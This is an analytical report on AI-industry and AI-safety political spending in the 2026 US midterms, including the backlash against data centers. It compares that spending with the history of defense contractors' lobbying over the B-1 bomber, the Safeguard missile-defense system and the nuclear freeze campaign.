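Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the AI groups held back because they had realized how unpopular AI had become. The groups may also have preferred primaries for ordinary reasons that apply in any year. In a safe seat, the primary decides who goes to Congress, and a few hundred thousand dollars can affect the result. The parties spend far more on contested general elections, and a network that wants friends in both parties makes enemies by helping one of them win the majority. These reasons don't explain as well why Leading the Future still had $34 million a week before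 the election, so the backlash probably had some effect.

### The close races

The industry network's largest spending on a competitive general election was in South Carolina. Darline Graham, a Republican, took over a Senate seat in July after her brother, Lindsey Graham, died. In an August debate she said, "We need to build data centers." *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) describes how her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, began calling her "Data Center Darline" and built a website with that name. A group that supports Democratic Senate candidates ran an advertisement against Graham claiming that data centers were "bankrolling her campaign."

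A poll in late October had the two candidates tied at 48 percent. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Andrews won by 51.1 percent to 46.7 and that the industry spent $4.8 million supporting Graham. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts the spending at nearly $4.1 million, some of which paid for Graham's primary runoff. The money gave Andrews something to attack, though Graham's support for data centers would probably have earned her the nickname anyway.

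The table lists the main House and Senate races where one of the networks or the allied Guardrails Alliance spent money and the general election was close or costly to its side. The figures come from Sataua and White and include primary spending.

| Race | Who spent, and for whom | Amount | Result for the spender |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Industry network for Darline Graham (R) | $4.8 million | Lost, 46.7–51.1 |
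| Montana 1st | Industry network for Aaron Flint (R) | $590,000 | Lost, 45.7–51.5 |
| North Carolina 1st | Industry network for Laurie Buckhout (R), primary only | $509,000 | Lost, 46.8–50.1 |
| North Carolina 1st | Guardrails Alliance against Buckhout | $612,000 | Won |
| Florida 25th | Industry network for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $260,000 | Won, 51.5–46.4 |
| Florida 25th | Safety network for Scott Singer (R) | $857,000 | Lost |
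| Alabama 2nd | Safety network for Rhett Marques (R), primary only | $960,000 | Lost |
| Colorado 8th | Safety network against Gabe Evans (R) | $600,000 | Won |
| Nebraska Senate | Safety network for Pete Ricketts (R) | $274,000 | Won, 50.3–43.7 |

In Montana, Flint conceded to the Democrat Sam Forstag. In North Carolina, the industry network had helped Buckhout win her primary but stayed out of the general election. In that election, Guardrails Alliance spent more against her than the network had spent for her. She lost to the incumbent, Don Davis, by about three points.

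The Florida race is the most useful for judging whether voters punished industry money, because the two networks were on opposite sides. The safety network spent more than three times as much as the industry network, but its candidate lost by five points.

The safety network did badly elsewhere too. It helped Marques win his primary in Alabama, but he lost to the Democratic incumbent, Shomari Figures, in a district redrawn to favor Republicans. About two thirds of the $2.7 million the network spent on the four races in the table went to losing candidates. Its clearest success was in Colorado, where Manny Rutinel, a Democrat, unseated Evans. Chris Larsen's super PAC, You Can Push Back, had also spent $977,000 to help Rutinel in his primary.

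Another conservative AI group, Alliance for a Better Future, spent about $2 million on Republican Senate candidates in Michigan, Maine and Iowa, all three of whom lost.

### The backlash against data centers

Voters also decided 41 local measures in 10 states that would restrict the building of data centers, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that voters approved all but one. Towns where residents organize to get such a measure on the ballot are likely to be more hostile to data centers than average, so the count probably overstates national opposition. Still, in a Gallup survey that Rouhandeh cites, seven in ten Americans opposed the construction of data centers in their own area.

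Voters who opposed data centers had mostly local and practical reasons. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity bills, land use and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution, which Black environmental organizers had been fighting for years.

In Texas, the argument over data centers was largely about taxes. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that James Talarico, the Democrat who won the Senate race, wanted to end a sales tax exemption for data centers that may cost the state $3.3 billion. Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship, had called on the incumbent to halt new projects until the legislature could meet. An organizer in El Paso told Ruddock that rural voters resented hearing there was no money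 for schools while the state gave billions to data centers.

None of these complaints is about catastrophic risk. A person can vote against a data center because of its water and power use and have no opinion on whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon. A law that made data centers pay for their own electricity would satisfy many of these voters without restricting the release of dangerous models. A ban on new data centers could slow AI training by limiting computing power, but a town that blocks a data center mainly causes the developer to look elsewhere.

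The two concerns overlap for some people. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despised the data centers, then mentioned automated jobs and the possibility that AI might "kill us all." In a September CNN poll, more than 75 percent of respondents had fears or concerns about the growth of AI, but that figure doesn't show how many of them were thinking of catastrophe.

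For safety advocates, the backlash is useful mainly because it makes support from the AI industry embarrassing. *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in the poll Guardrails Alliance commissioned, a quarter of likely voters said they would switch parties for a candidate who took a strong stand against AI companies and data center construction. The real number is surely smaller, since few people change parties over one issue. The question also combined AI companies with data centers, so the result can't show how many votes a frontier safety law would win.

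### How much the Democratic year explains

According to Friedman (2026), in *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*, Democrats took at least seven Senate seats and five governorships from Republicans, and NBC projected that they would hold at least 258 House seats, their most since 1993. With a swing that large, a Republican in a close race was likely to lose regardless of who paid for the advertisements.

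Party predicts the results in the table better than AI policy does. Republicans lost every race except Nebraska's, including the Florida and Alabama races, where the safety network supported them. The industry network supported one Democrat in the table, who won.

The other Senate races make even the South Carolina result look less like a vote against AI money. Democrats also won in Kansas, where AI groups had spent only $81,000, and in Texas, where White lists crypto money but none from AI groups. If Republicans could lose in those states, Graham could have lost without the nickname "Data Center Darline." The nickname may have added to her losing margin of 4.4 points, but nobody has tested this by comparing AI-backed Republicans with similar Republicans who had no such backing.

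The Democratic wave and the backlash are hard to separate fully, because the backlash may have contributed to the wave. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow 2026) credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats win. President Trump had tied his economic program to the AI industry, so voters angry about a data center had a reason to blame Republicans. The ballot measures are better evidence of the backlash than the candidates' results, because they had no party label and concerned only data centers. A good year for Democrats could hardly explain 40 defeats out of 41.

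### Why win rates mislead

Fairshake, the crypto super PAC that Leading the Future copied, claimed it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026, or about 92 percent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the races by how competitive they were.

| Fairshake's races in 2026 | Won | Total | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was a clear or likely favorite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
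| Competitive | 10 | 18 | 56% |
| Both | 84 | 92 | 91% |

(White's total differs slightly from the one Fairshake gave.) The overall rate is high because Fairshake's candidate was expected to win four fifths of the races. The rate also counts a small gift to a safe incumbent the same as an eight-figure campaign. Crypto groups spent about $150,000 in each of 26 seats, or about $4 million in total, a little over 2 percent of their budget. A group could add 26 easy wins to its record for less than the industry network spent on Graham. Fairshake did much worse measured in dollars, since about half of the $154.5 million it spent went to candidates who lost.

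Spending on safe seats can earn a group goodwill in Congress, because a member who would have won anyway may still return a donor's calls. A group's win rate therefore overstates its power over voters and is almost no guide to its influence on the people who take office.

Fairshake's most expensive defeat was in Ohio. In 2024 it had taken credit when Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, lost his Senate seat. Brown ran for the state's other seat in 2026 and beat the Republican Jon Husted, even though crypto groups spent $64 million against him. White thinks the result has greatly weakened these groups, because much of their leverage came from lawmakers' fear of them. White seems right about the fear, but the result is poor evidence about what the money can do, because crypto groups spent heavily against Brown both times and each race went to the party that was having a good year.

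As lieutenant governor, Husted welcomed data centers, but in the Senate he sponsored a bill to stop households from paying for the grid upgrades the centers require. According to Rouhandeh, groups skeptical of AI spent more against him than against anyone else.

The crypto industry did better in primaries, where $30.8 million of the $48.5 million it spent on competitive contests backed winners. This fits the AI networks' preference for primaries, where voters can't choose by party.

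### What each side said, and what it has left

The industry network lost its largest general-election bet, but most of the Republicans whom Public First's network supported in the closest races also lost. Stan reported that Public First called the elections "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but in doing so Public First treated a vote against Republicans as a vote for AI regulation.

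The crypto and AI industries did not describe the elections as a defeat, according to White. Some facts support a favorable view of Leading the Future's results: Bores lost, Moskowitz won, and most of the group's general-election money went to candidates who were never in danger of losing. If the goal was to gain allies in the next Congress, the money may have been well spent. But that Congress will have many more Democrats, and according to Rouhandeh's account of *Newsweek*'s ratings of members, Democrats are on average much more skeptical of data centers than Republicans are.

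OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Politico in October that AI companies' spending on politicians was clearly not working (published in Russian translation as ИноСМИ, *Полное отсутствие понимания*, 2026). He doubted that political money would make people like AI more, and he thought the industry should deal with the problems that worried them. Altman was talking about public opinion, while Leading the Future's stated purpose is to influence who makes the laws. He also wanted to distance OpenAI from the network. His remark is still notable because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was a main donor to the network.

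Brockman was withdrawing too, and told OpenAI staff that he had no plans to give the network a second $25 million because the first had become "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

Leading the Future had about $20 million left, enough for two more campaigns the size of the one against Bores. Crypto groups have a much larger reserve, around $90 million. *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that they had spent about $170 million of a fund of roughly $260 million. Unless Andreessen Horowitz or new donors make up for Brockman's absence, Leading the Future will start the next cycle with about a fifth of the $100 million it announced at its launch.

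## Defense contractors and the politics of nuclear weapons

Before AI companies did, American defense contractors faced safety campaigners who had far less money than they had. From the late 1960s, peace groups, churches and scientists tried to stop particular nuclear weapons, and the companies that built those weapons worked to save them. Congress voted on the weapons repeatedly, which makes the contractors' influence easier to study than the AI industry's.

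### The iron triangle

Gordon Adams, a defense analyst who later oversaw national security budgets in the Clinton White House, called the alliance behind weapons programs an "iron triangle." As he explains in Responsible Statecraft's *When Carter killed the B-1 Bomber*, a program needs a military service that wants it, a contractor that develops and promotes it, and members of Congress who will fund it.

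The military service, the contractor and the members of Congress each gain from the others. The service gets a new weapon and a larger budget, the contractor gets years of sales, and the members get jobs for their districts and campaign contributions. Most members of the armed services committees and defense appropriations subcommittees represent places with bases or defense factories, and few people outside the trade press follow their committee work.

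The alliance can exist without a conspiracy. Nick Kotz, the journalist who wrote *Wild Blue Yonder*, a history of the B-1 bomber, called it "a community of interests, backgrounds, professions and ideologies" (quoted in Summers 1988). An Air Force officer, a Rockwell engineer and a senator from California could all sincerely believe that the country needed a new bomber. If Adams's theory is right, a program is in danger when one of its three supporters loses interest, and this prediction can be tested against events.

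### How contractors built support

For his book *The Iron Triangle*, Adams studied seven contractors, including Boeing, Northrop and Rockwell. They kept offices in Washington, hired former officials, gave money through PACs and sat on committees that advised the government.

Defense contractors also spread work across many states. Kotz reports in *The Chesapeake Bay Goose Hunt, the Beautiful Secretary* that the B-1 brought contracts to 5,200 companies in 48 states. That gave almost every senator a local reason to support the bomber. Chuck Spinney, a longtime critic of Pentagon spending, calls this "political engineering," and POGO saw the same pattern in the Air Force's choice of suppliers for a later bomber. No single company makes everything that goes into a bomber, so some of this spread is ordinary business, and the number of states doesn't prove a political motive by itself.

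Many of the contractors' lobbyists had previously worked for the government. Avco, which hoped to earn up to $1 billion by building the B-1's wings in Nashville, had a retired Air Force colonel as its Washington lobbyist. The practice continues. The 11 contractors that work on American land-based nuclear missiles employ 275 lobbyists, the great majority of whom once held influential government jobs, according to the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint.

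### The ban on contractors' contributions

The law limited contractors' campaign gifts much more than their lobbying. Congress banned corporate gifts to federal candidates in 1907 and political contributions by federal contractors in 1940. The contractor ban is meant to stop companies from buying contracts and officials from demanding money from companies that depend on them. It applies from the time a company starts negotiating for a contract until it finishes the work. The same ban raised the question about Perplexity's gift to Leading the Future.

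Contractors could still run ordinary company PACs. Congress made this explicit in 1974, after a lawsuit against the contractor TRW had raised doubts about their legality. A PAC could give a candidate up to $5,000 per election, the same limit as today. A committee chairman could therefore receive at most $10,000 from a contractor's PAC for a primary and general election, a tiny sum compared with a program worth billions.

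The contractors still spend much more on lobbying than on contributions. Over four recent election cycles, the 11 missile contractors spent $226 million on lobbying, by the Quincy Institute's count, and gave $87 million to members of Congress. Because of the ban, those contributions must have come from PACs and individuals, not from the companies' own accounts.

### The campaign for the B-1

The Air Force wanted the B-1 to replace the B-52, a bomber from the 1950s. The new plane would fly fast and close to the ground to avoid Soviet radar. Rockwell won the main contract in 1970. By early 1976, the projected cost of the planned 244 planes had reached $21.2 billion, more than twice an early estimate, according to Senator William Proxmire, a leading critic. His figures appear in Ragan's *The Pros and Cons of National Defense* (1979), a thesis by an Air Force officer who had access to the service's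 files.

A coalition of about 25 labor, church and environmental groups opposed the B-1 bomber. A Quaker organization had started the campaign with volunteers and a very small budget, according to *The B-1 Bomber*, a University of Delaware teaching case. Each group could use its own argument. The National Taxpayers Union attacked the cost, environmentalists attacked the fuel use, and a public employees' union advertised how many hospitals the price of one bomber could build. Labor was divided because the autoworkers' union, which represented aerospace workers, supported the plane.

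The B-1's opponents were still far from winning in 1974. Only 31 senators voted to halve the bomber's development money, and the House rejected an attempt to end the program by 309 votes to 94. But the Air Force and Rockwell thought the threat was growing, and Kotz reports that they set up a joint lobbying operation in direct response, which makes it a clear case of counter-mobilization.

At meetings in the Pentagon, officers and company lobbyists went through Congress member by member and matched each one with the person most likely to persuade them, which they called "who's on who." That person might be a subcontractor's lobbyist, the head of the autoworkers' union or the president. The participants wrote the assignments in code, and Kotz points out that federal law forbids executive branch officials to lobby Congress. The Department of Defense's *Analysis of House Voting Records*, a memo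 to the defense secretary, is consistent with his account. It sorts House members into "Firm, Swing, Loss," based on votes including one on the B-1.

In August 1976 Rockwell also asked 140,000 shareholders to contact their senators and representatives. Supervisors gave workers information packets and offered them stationery, envelopes and stamps, and the company later counted more than 80,000 letters, according to Ragan. Proxmire listed other activities, including newspaper advertisements, dues to eight trade and military associations that supported the plane, and an internal group called Operation Common Sense that courted veterans' organizations. He asked whether Rockwell had charged any of this to its government contracts. Auditors investigated, but the government didn't release their report.

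Rockwell's polls suggest why it was useful to have others speak for the B-1. In a 1975 survey of 1,000 West Virginia households, only 1 percent trusted defense contractors most on national defense. In a national survey a year later, 57 percent favored the B-1 and 16 percent opposed it. But only 23 percent had heard or read anything about the plane in the previous few months, and 62 percent either had no opinion on postponing it or were willing to let their representative decide. The plane was popular, but most people paid it little attention, so a politician could oppose it without much risk.

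### Cancellation and the research money

The coalition helped make the B-1 an issue in the 1976 presidential campaign, and Jimmy Carter called the plane wasteful. After the election, he gave nearly everyone involved the impression that he would change his mind, according to Time's *Carter's Big Decision*, but he canceled production on June 30, 1977.

Time reported that Carter wrote out 49 arguments for and against the B-1 and found a Brookings Institution study especially useful. The study recommended arming the old B-52s with cruise missiles, which could fly into the Soviet Union while the bombers stayed outside its defenses. The B-1's opponents therefore had an advantage that campaigners often lack, because the president could reject the plane without giving up its mission.

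Adams gives more credit to the Air Force's lack of enthusiasm. The defense budget was shrinking, and the service cared more about its new F-15 and F-16 fighters. He remembers standing on one side of the House door with other peace lobbyists while uniformed Air Force lobbyists stood on the other, both groups urging members to end production. This fits his theory, but two years earlier Air Force officers had been running the campaign that Kotz describes. By the time they lobbied against the plane, their commander in chief had already canceled it, so they may simply have been carrying out his policy.

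Carter ended production of the B-1 but not research on it. Three weeks after his announcement, the Senate voted 71 to 27 against cutting $200 million from the plane's research budget, according to *95th Congress > Senate > Vote 306* in Voteview's database of congressional votes. In September the House voted 202 to 199 to remove production money from the next defense bill, according to Voteview's page on that vote.

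In his *Budget Rescissions Message to the Congress* (1977), Carter also asked Congress to take back $462 million it had already approved for production. The House refused in December but agreed the following February, according to Voteview's records of the two votes. Adams remembers the 202–199 vote as the one that took this money back, but that vote was on a different bill.

The research money kept the B-1 available. The Air Force completed a fourth test plane and flew the four planes for more than 2,000 hours, according to *Case Study of Risk Management in the USAF B-1B Bomber Program* (Bodilly, 1993), a RAND study. The contractor's friends in Congress wanted this. So did the Pentagon, which, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Tale of Two Bombers* (2006), kept the planes flying in case the country later needed them. Time magazine pointed out in 1977 that continued research would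 leave Carter's options open.

The cruise missile had justified canceling the B-1, but it later became a reason to build the plane. Later Pentagon studies looked for an aircraft to carry cruise missiles and found that the best candidate was a version of the B-1, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

### Reagan's revival

By 1980 Iran was holding American hostages, the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan, and politicians in both parties wanted a new bomber. Congress passed a law requiring one by 1987 that could carry cruise missiles, which ruled out the FB-111, a cheaper rival to the B-1. Bodilly reports Kotz's claim that members whose districts stood to gain from the B-1 had added the cruise missile requirement. Rockwell would make most of the B-1's parts in the California district of Representative Robert Dornan, one of the plane's keenest supporters, according to The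 Christian Science Monitor's *New design touches, $200 million price tag, and all*.

Ronald Reagan had criticized Carter for canceling the B-1 bomber, but its revival wasn't certain even after Reagan won the election. His defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, doubted that the plane was worth its price when a stealth bomber would replace it within a few years. Rockwell estimated that 100 planes would cost $20.5 billion, while analysts at Strategic Air Command, which would fly them, estimated $27 billion. When Weinberger seemed ready to reject the plane, the Air Force pressed Rockwell to commit to the $20.5 billion figure. Rockwell did so without agreeing to the details of a contract.

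Reagan approved the 100 planes in 1981. Congress capped the program at $20.5 billion, and the Pentagon stayed under the cap partly by buying spare parts and essential support equipment separately. Kotz put the final cost at $28 billion, though inflation probably accounts for some of the difference. The planes arrived on schedule but did not perform as well as the Air Force had promised. Bodilly attributes this partly to the political bargain, which fixed the price and the delivery date, so only performance could be compromised.

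### The missile-defense fight of 1969

In 1969, eight years before the B-1's cancellation, opponents of another nuclear system came just as close to winning, without a president on their side. Richard Nixon had asked Congress to fund Safeguard, a system for shooting down incoming nuclear missiles. Scientists argued publicly over it, students and professors protested, and people near the proposed sites held angry meetings, according to Time's *The ABM*. Many residents objected because they wanted to use the land for something else, or because they feared that the missiles would be unsafe and would make their town a target.

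The scientists gave senators a reason to oppose Safeguard without opposing defense in general. Senator Edmund Muskie told his colleagues that "an impressive array of scientific skepticism" had persuaded him, according to the Congressional Record. Declassified documents at the National Security Archive show that Nixon's science advisers and Bell Laboratories, which was helping to develop the system, also had doubts. Senators could not have read these documents at the time, but the doubts recorded in them suggest that the critics' technical case was strong.

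The Senate Armed Services Committee, which usually protected weapons programs, was also divided, approving Safeguard by only 10 votes to 7. Most observers could not remember an earlier minority report by its members against a major defense system, according to a Canadian diplomat's message in University of Toronto's *Washington, DC to External- Senate Vote on ABM Deployment*.

The outcome of the Senate vote on August 6 depended partly on Margaret Chase Smith, a Maine Republican who opposed any spending on Safeguard, even for research. Other opponents were willing to fund research and block only deployment. To get her vote, they persuaded her to propose an amendment ending all work on Safeguard while allowing research on other missile defenses, according to Time's *Moving Ahead, Nixon Style*. The vote was tied, so the amendment failed.

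The table shows the House votes on the B-1 alongside the Senate votes on Safeguard. The Safeguard figures come from Voteview's records of the Smith amendment, a second amendment that would have barred deployment, and a 1970 vote on more sites.

| Vote | President's position on the weapon | Votes to stop it | Votes to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard, all work, August 1969 | For | 50 | 50 |
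| Safeguard, deployment, August 1969 | For | 49 | 51 |
| Safeguard, more sites, August 1970 | For | 47 | 52 |
| B-1, new production money, September 1977 | Against | 202 | 199 |
| B-1, money already approved, December 1977 | Against | 166 | 191 |
| B-1, money already approved, February 1978 | Against | 234 | 182 |

Congress split almost evenly in the closest votes on each weapon, and the president's side won. Two weapons are too few to prove a rule, and the House defied Carter in December 1977. Still, the B-1's opponents probably couldn't have won in September of that year if Carter had wanted the plane.

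Safeguard's opponents lost the vote in 1969 but later got much of what they wanted. A 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union strictly limited both countries' missile defenses. The treaty allowed the United States to defend Washington, but the Nixon administration quietly gave up that plan because of opposition in Congress and among the public, according to the U.S. Army's *Senate ratifies ABM Treaty*. The treaty had other causes, including Soviet interest in a deal. The B-1's opponents had a less lasting success, since the plane returned within four years of their victory.

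### What contracts and contributions explain

Political scientists have tried to measure the contractors' influence by comparing members of Congress with similar ideologies but different local interests. They usually score ideology from a member's other votes. If conservative senators with B-1 subcontractors in their states supported the plane no more often than other conservative senators, the contracts probably changed few votes.

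Most of this research has found that ideology matters much more than local contracts. Richard Fleisher reached that conclusion in a 1985 study of Senate votes on the B-1, and James Lindsay found much the same in a 1990 study of votes on strategic weapons. For a typical vote on a nuclear weapon, contracts add little to what a member's ideology predicts.

*Economic Interests and Congressional Voting on Security Issues* (2008) disputes this consensus, using important Senate votes from 1947 to 2000. It argues that earlier researchers defined economic interest too narrowly by counting only what a state earned from military work. A state whose companies depend on foreign trade, for example, may have a large stake in American military power even if it builds no weapons. The paper also argues that the influence of ideology changed so much over those decades that results from one period may not apply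 to another.

Contracts may also shape ideology, which makes their effect harder to measure. *Defense Department Spending and "Hawkish" Voting in the House of Representatives* describes a theory that members start by protecting local defense jobs and come to support the Pentagon more generally. If that is right, controlling for ideology hides part of the contracts' effect. But omitting it will exaggerate the effect if hawkish members seek out defense work for their districts.

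The effect of contributions is even harder to judge, because contractors have good reason to give to members who already agree with them. Recorded votes are also a poor measure of a donor's influence, since voters and opponents can see them. A grateful member could do more for a contractor in committee, by protecting a program's budget or adding a condition that only one company's plane can meet.

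Bartels (1991), in *Constituency Opinion and Congressional Policy Making*, compared House members' 1981 votes on defense spending with opinion in their districts. He estimated that public demand for a stronger defense added almost $17 billion, or about 10 percent, to the Pentagon's budget for the next year. Contractors benefited from that demand, but events in Iran and Afghanistan had done much to create it.

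Local contracts can still matter, because a small average effect can decide a close vote. If two members had switched sides in September 1977, the House would have kept the B-1's production money.

### Did contractors lead or follow?

Some accounts of the B-1 bomber hardly mention contractors' lobbying. *A Tale of Two Bombers* explains its history through presidents and their strategies. The Kennedy administration canceled an earlier bomber, the B-70. Lyndon Johnson's defense secretary delayed the plane that became the B-1, Nixon revived it, Carter canceled it, and Reagan brought it back. North American Aviation, which became part of Rockwell in 1967, was the contractor throughout, so its influence can't explain why the decisions changed. Elections, new technology and events abroad are better explanations.

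The magazine's publisher, then called the Air Force Association, was one of the B-1's most loyal supporters, so the magazine is not a neutral source. But the plane's supporters had serious military arguments, and the Air Force would have wanted a faster plane no matter which company built it. The Heritage Foundation's *Congress and the Manned Penetrating Bomber Debate* (1980) argued that the newest B-52s were 18 years old and too slow at low altitude to escape Soviet fighters.

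*Congress and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay, 1991) found that Congress's influence over nuclear weapons policy had grown dramatically since the 1960s, which gave contractors more people to persuade. The government already wanted a bomber and was choosing among designs when Rockwell made its clearest contribution to the revival, promising a price that Weinberger could accept. Contractors probably had more influence over which weapon the government bought, and whether a canceled one remained available, than over whether it wanted such a weapon at all.

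The B-2, the stealth bomber that followed, shows how little a contractor could do once the strategy changed. Its builder, Northrop, was also among the companies Adams had studied. In 1981 the Pentagon planned to buy 132 of the planes, but after the Cold War ended it bought 21.

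## The nuclear freeze campaign and the comparison with AI

The campaigns against the B-1 and Safeguard each opposed a single weapon. In April 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defense researcher in Massachusetts, proposed a broader halt. Her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with new missiles and aircraft for delivering them.

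Peace groups were already calling for an American moratorium. Forsberg told them that most of the public would agree if the halt also applied to the Soviet Union, as Wittner recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. She planned to win over peace groups first, then larger organizations and the general public, and only then to take the issue into elections. Local activists moved faster and put the freeze on the ballot in western Massachusetts in November 1980, where 59 of 62 towns voted for it.

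The campaign grew quickly once Ronald Reagan took office, because he was expanding the nuclear arsenal and some of his officials talked about winning a nuclear war. In June 1982 nearly a million people rallied in New York in what was then the largest political demonstration in US history.

### The 1982 ballot measures

Ten states voted on freeze measures in the fall of 1982, and nine approved them. These states, together with some cities and counties that also voted, held about a third of the American electorate. New Jersey's measure won 66 percent of the vote (Ballotpedia, *New Jersey Public Question No. 1 (1982)*), and California's won 52.3 percent (UC Law SF, 1982). Arizona rejected its measure, which would also have created a "Peace Sunday" (Ballotpedia, *Arizona Proposition 201, Peace Sunday and Nuclear Weapons Freeze Initiative (1982)*). The measures had little legal force. California's,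 for example, only required the governor to write to the president and other federal officials.

Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* reports that freeze supporters in California spent about $2 million on advertisements. Harold Willens, a wealthy backer, paid for much of the campaign and made decisions for it from Los Angeles, which annoyed activists elsewhere in the state. One complained that the advertising had done nothing to build local networks that could produce 100 letters to Congress at short notice. Opponents ran a television advertisement with the actor Charlton Heston, but Maar does not give its cost.

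Elsewhere both sides had little money. Oregon's campaign had four paid staff. The Wisconsin campaign told supporters it was starting from "Cash Zero", while the committee against it charged $5 for membership, according to papers in the Reagan Library's *Nuclear Freeze (6 of 16)*. The day after the November vote, the Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982) blamed the result partly on the shortage of state and local anti-freeze groups. Neither Wittner nor Maar gives a budget for the national campaign.

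California's campaign had far more money than Oregon's or Wisconsin's, but it won by less than five points. California was Reagan's home state, and he campaigned against the freeze there, so the narrow margin doesn't show that the campaign's advertising failed.

### Congress and the 1984 election

In August 1982 the House rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202 and chose a substitute that the administration preferred. It passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Republican Senate rejected a similar one later that year. Even the House version was nonbinding and left the two governments to decide "when and how" to freeze. The following week, Congress authorized money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. Members risked little by voting for the resolution, since it didn't cancel any contracts.

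The freeze movement may have helped delay the MX missile. In December 1982 Congress withheld the money to build the first five missiles. *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983) called this the first successful rebellion against a major American weapons program. But Congress withheld the money only until the administration found a way to protect the missiles from attack. Two earlier plans to protect them had failed, and the lack of a workable plan could have delayed the MX even without protests.

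Support for the freeze averaged 72 percent across five polls in 1983. The Democrats put it in their 1984 platform, but their candidate, Walter Mondale, did not make arms control a defining issue, and Reagan easily won reelection. Many people evidently supported the freeze but were still willing to vote for candidates who opposed it. In 1982, for example, Californians approved the freeze and, on the same ballot, elected a freeze opponent, Pete Wilson, to the Senate. Press coverage fell sharply after 1983, and in 1987 the campaign merged with an older disarmament group.

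### The organized opposition

The Reagan administration led the fight against the freeze. Until the end of 1981, it had worried more about protests in Europe, according to *The SDI, a further challenge for the US anti-nuclear movement*. That changed in March 1982, when Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield announced a freeze resolution. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, chaired a group of officials from the Pentagon, the State Department, the CIA and other agencies, and told them to travel the country speaking against the freeze. Elizabeth Dole, who ran the White House's public liaison office, set up a "Wisconsin Anti Freeze Effort" that lobbied the state's governor and placed opinion articles. The campaign fits counter-mobilization in its timing, targets and aim, though here the government organized it.

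Reagan also said that "foreign agents" had helped start the campaign. The FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union controlled it.

Opponents of the freeze believed the Soviet Union was ahead in nuclear weapons, so a freeze would lock in its lead and leave it no reason to agree to cuts. They also doubted that anyone could verify a freeze without on-site inspections, which the Soviet Union refused to allow. Freeze campaigners replied that a total ban was easier to check than a partial one, because any test or new production would be a violation. They were probably right about tests, which sensors could detect from a distance, but production inside a factory was much harder to detect.

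In March 1983, while the House was debating the freeze, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to shoot down incoming missiles. Maar argues that SDI took away the movement's momentum by offering another way to end the nuclear threat. SDI also offered contractors new work, whereas a freeze would have ended much of their existing work.

Three private groups that opposed the freeze also mattered. The American Security Council, founded in the 1950s to keep files on suspected communists, ran a Coalition for Peace Through Strength that lobbied for more military spending and against arms control, according to Militarist Monitor's *American Security Council Foundation*. One of the Council's directors, the retired general Daniel Graham, was promoting a space-based missile defense two years before Reagan announced his.

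The Committee on the Present Danger, a group of former officials, academics, union leaders and executives, opposed arms control in general. Its influence came mainly from its members' jobs in government. Thirty-three of them, including Reagan, served in his first administration, according to the International Relations Center's *Committee on the Present Danger* (1989).

Religious conservatives were the third group. Jerry Falwell, the Baptist minister who led the Moral Majority, bought full-page newspaper advertisements against "freezeniks." But evangelicals favored a freeze by more than three to one in a Gallup poll, and the Catholic bishops also supported it.

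### How much contractors paid

The evidence that contractors paid for much of this opposition is thin. The most likely recipient of their money is the American Security Council. Lockheed, Boeing and General Dynamics were funding it heavily by 1983, according to Powerbase's *American Security Council, extract from The "Terrorism" Industry*, but the extract gives no amounts and comes from a book very hostile to the Council. A February 1982 letter in the Reagan Library's *American Security Council and Coalition for Peace through Strength* lists a vice president of the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas among the coalition's co-chairmen, alongside Falwell. The letter also mentions more than 400 "major contributors" without naming any.

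The Council's $5 million television campaign began before the 1982 freeze votes and sought a broad change in defense policy. One of its films was about communism in Latin America, according to *Attack on the Americas!* (Fitzpatrick, 1981). Even if contractors paid for the whole campaign, most of that money was not spent on opposing the freeze.

The Committee on the Present Danger can't have received much from contractors, because its 1984 budget was $300,000 and it accepted no more than $10,000 a year from any one source. Wisconsin's committee against the freeze listed veterans, clergy, professors and several business executives, but identified none of them as working for a missile or aircraft company.

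Contractors may have given through nonprofits without leaving a public trace. But they also had good reasons to stay out. A freeze needed the agreement of the president, who was campaigning against it at public expense. Openly joining him might also have hurt the case against the freeze, since Rockwell's own polling had found that the public had little trust in contractors.

Businesses did lobby openly when a particular sale was in danger. In October 1981, the Senate was about to vote on selling radar planes to Saudi Arabia. A memo dated October 26, in the Reagan Library's files on the Council, said that business groups were working "very closely" with the White House and had become highly visible. The memo recommended publicizing veterans' and other groups instead, because the companies' $35 billion in Saudi business didn't convince people that the sale served national security.

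The table converts some sums from the period to 2026 dollars, using approximate changes in consumer prices.

| | At the time | In 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Company PAC's limit per candidate per election, 1974 | $5,000 | About $34,000 |
| Three conservative groups' spending against the SALT II arms treaty, around 1979 | Almost $4 million | About $18 million |
| American Security Council's television campaign, 1981 | $5 million | About $18 million |
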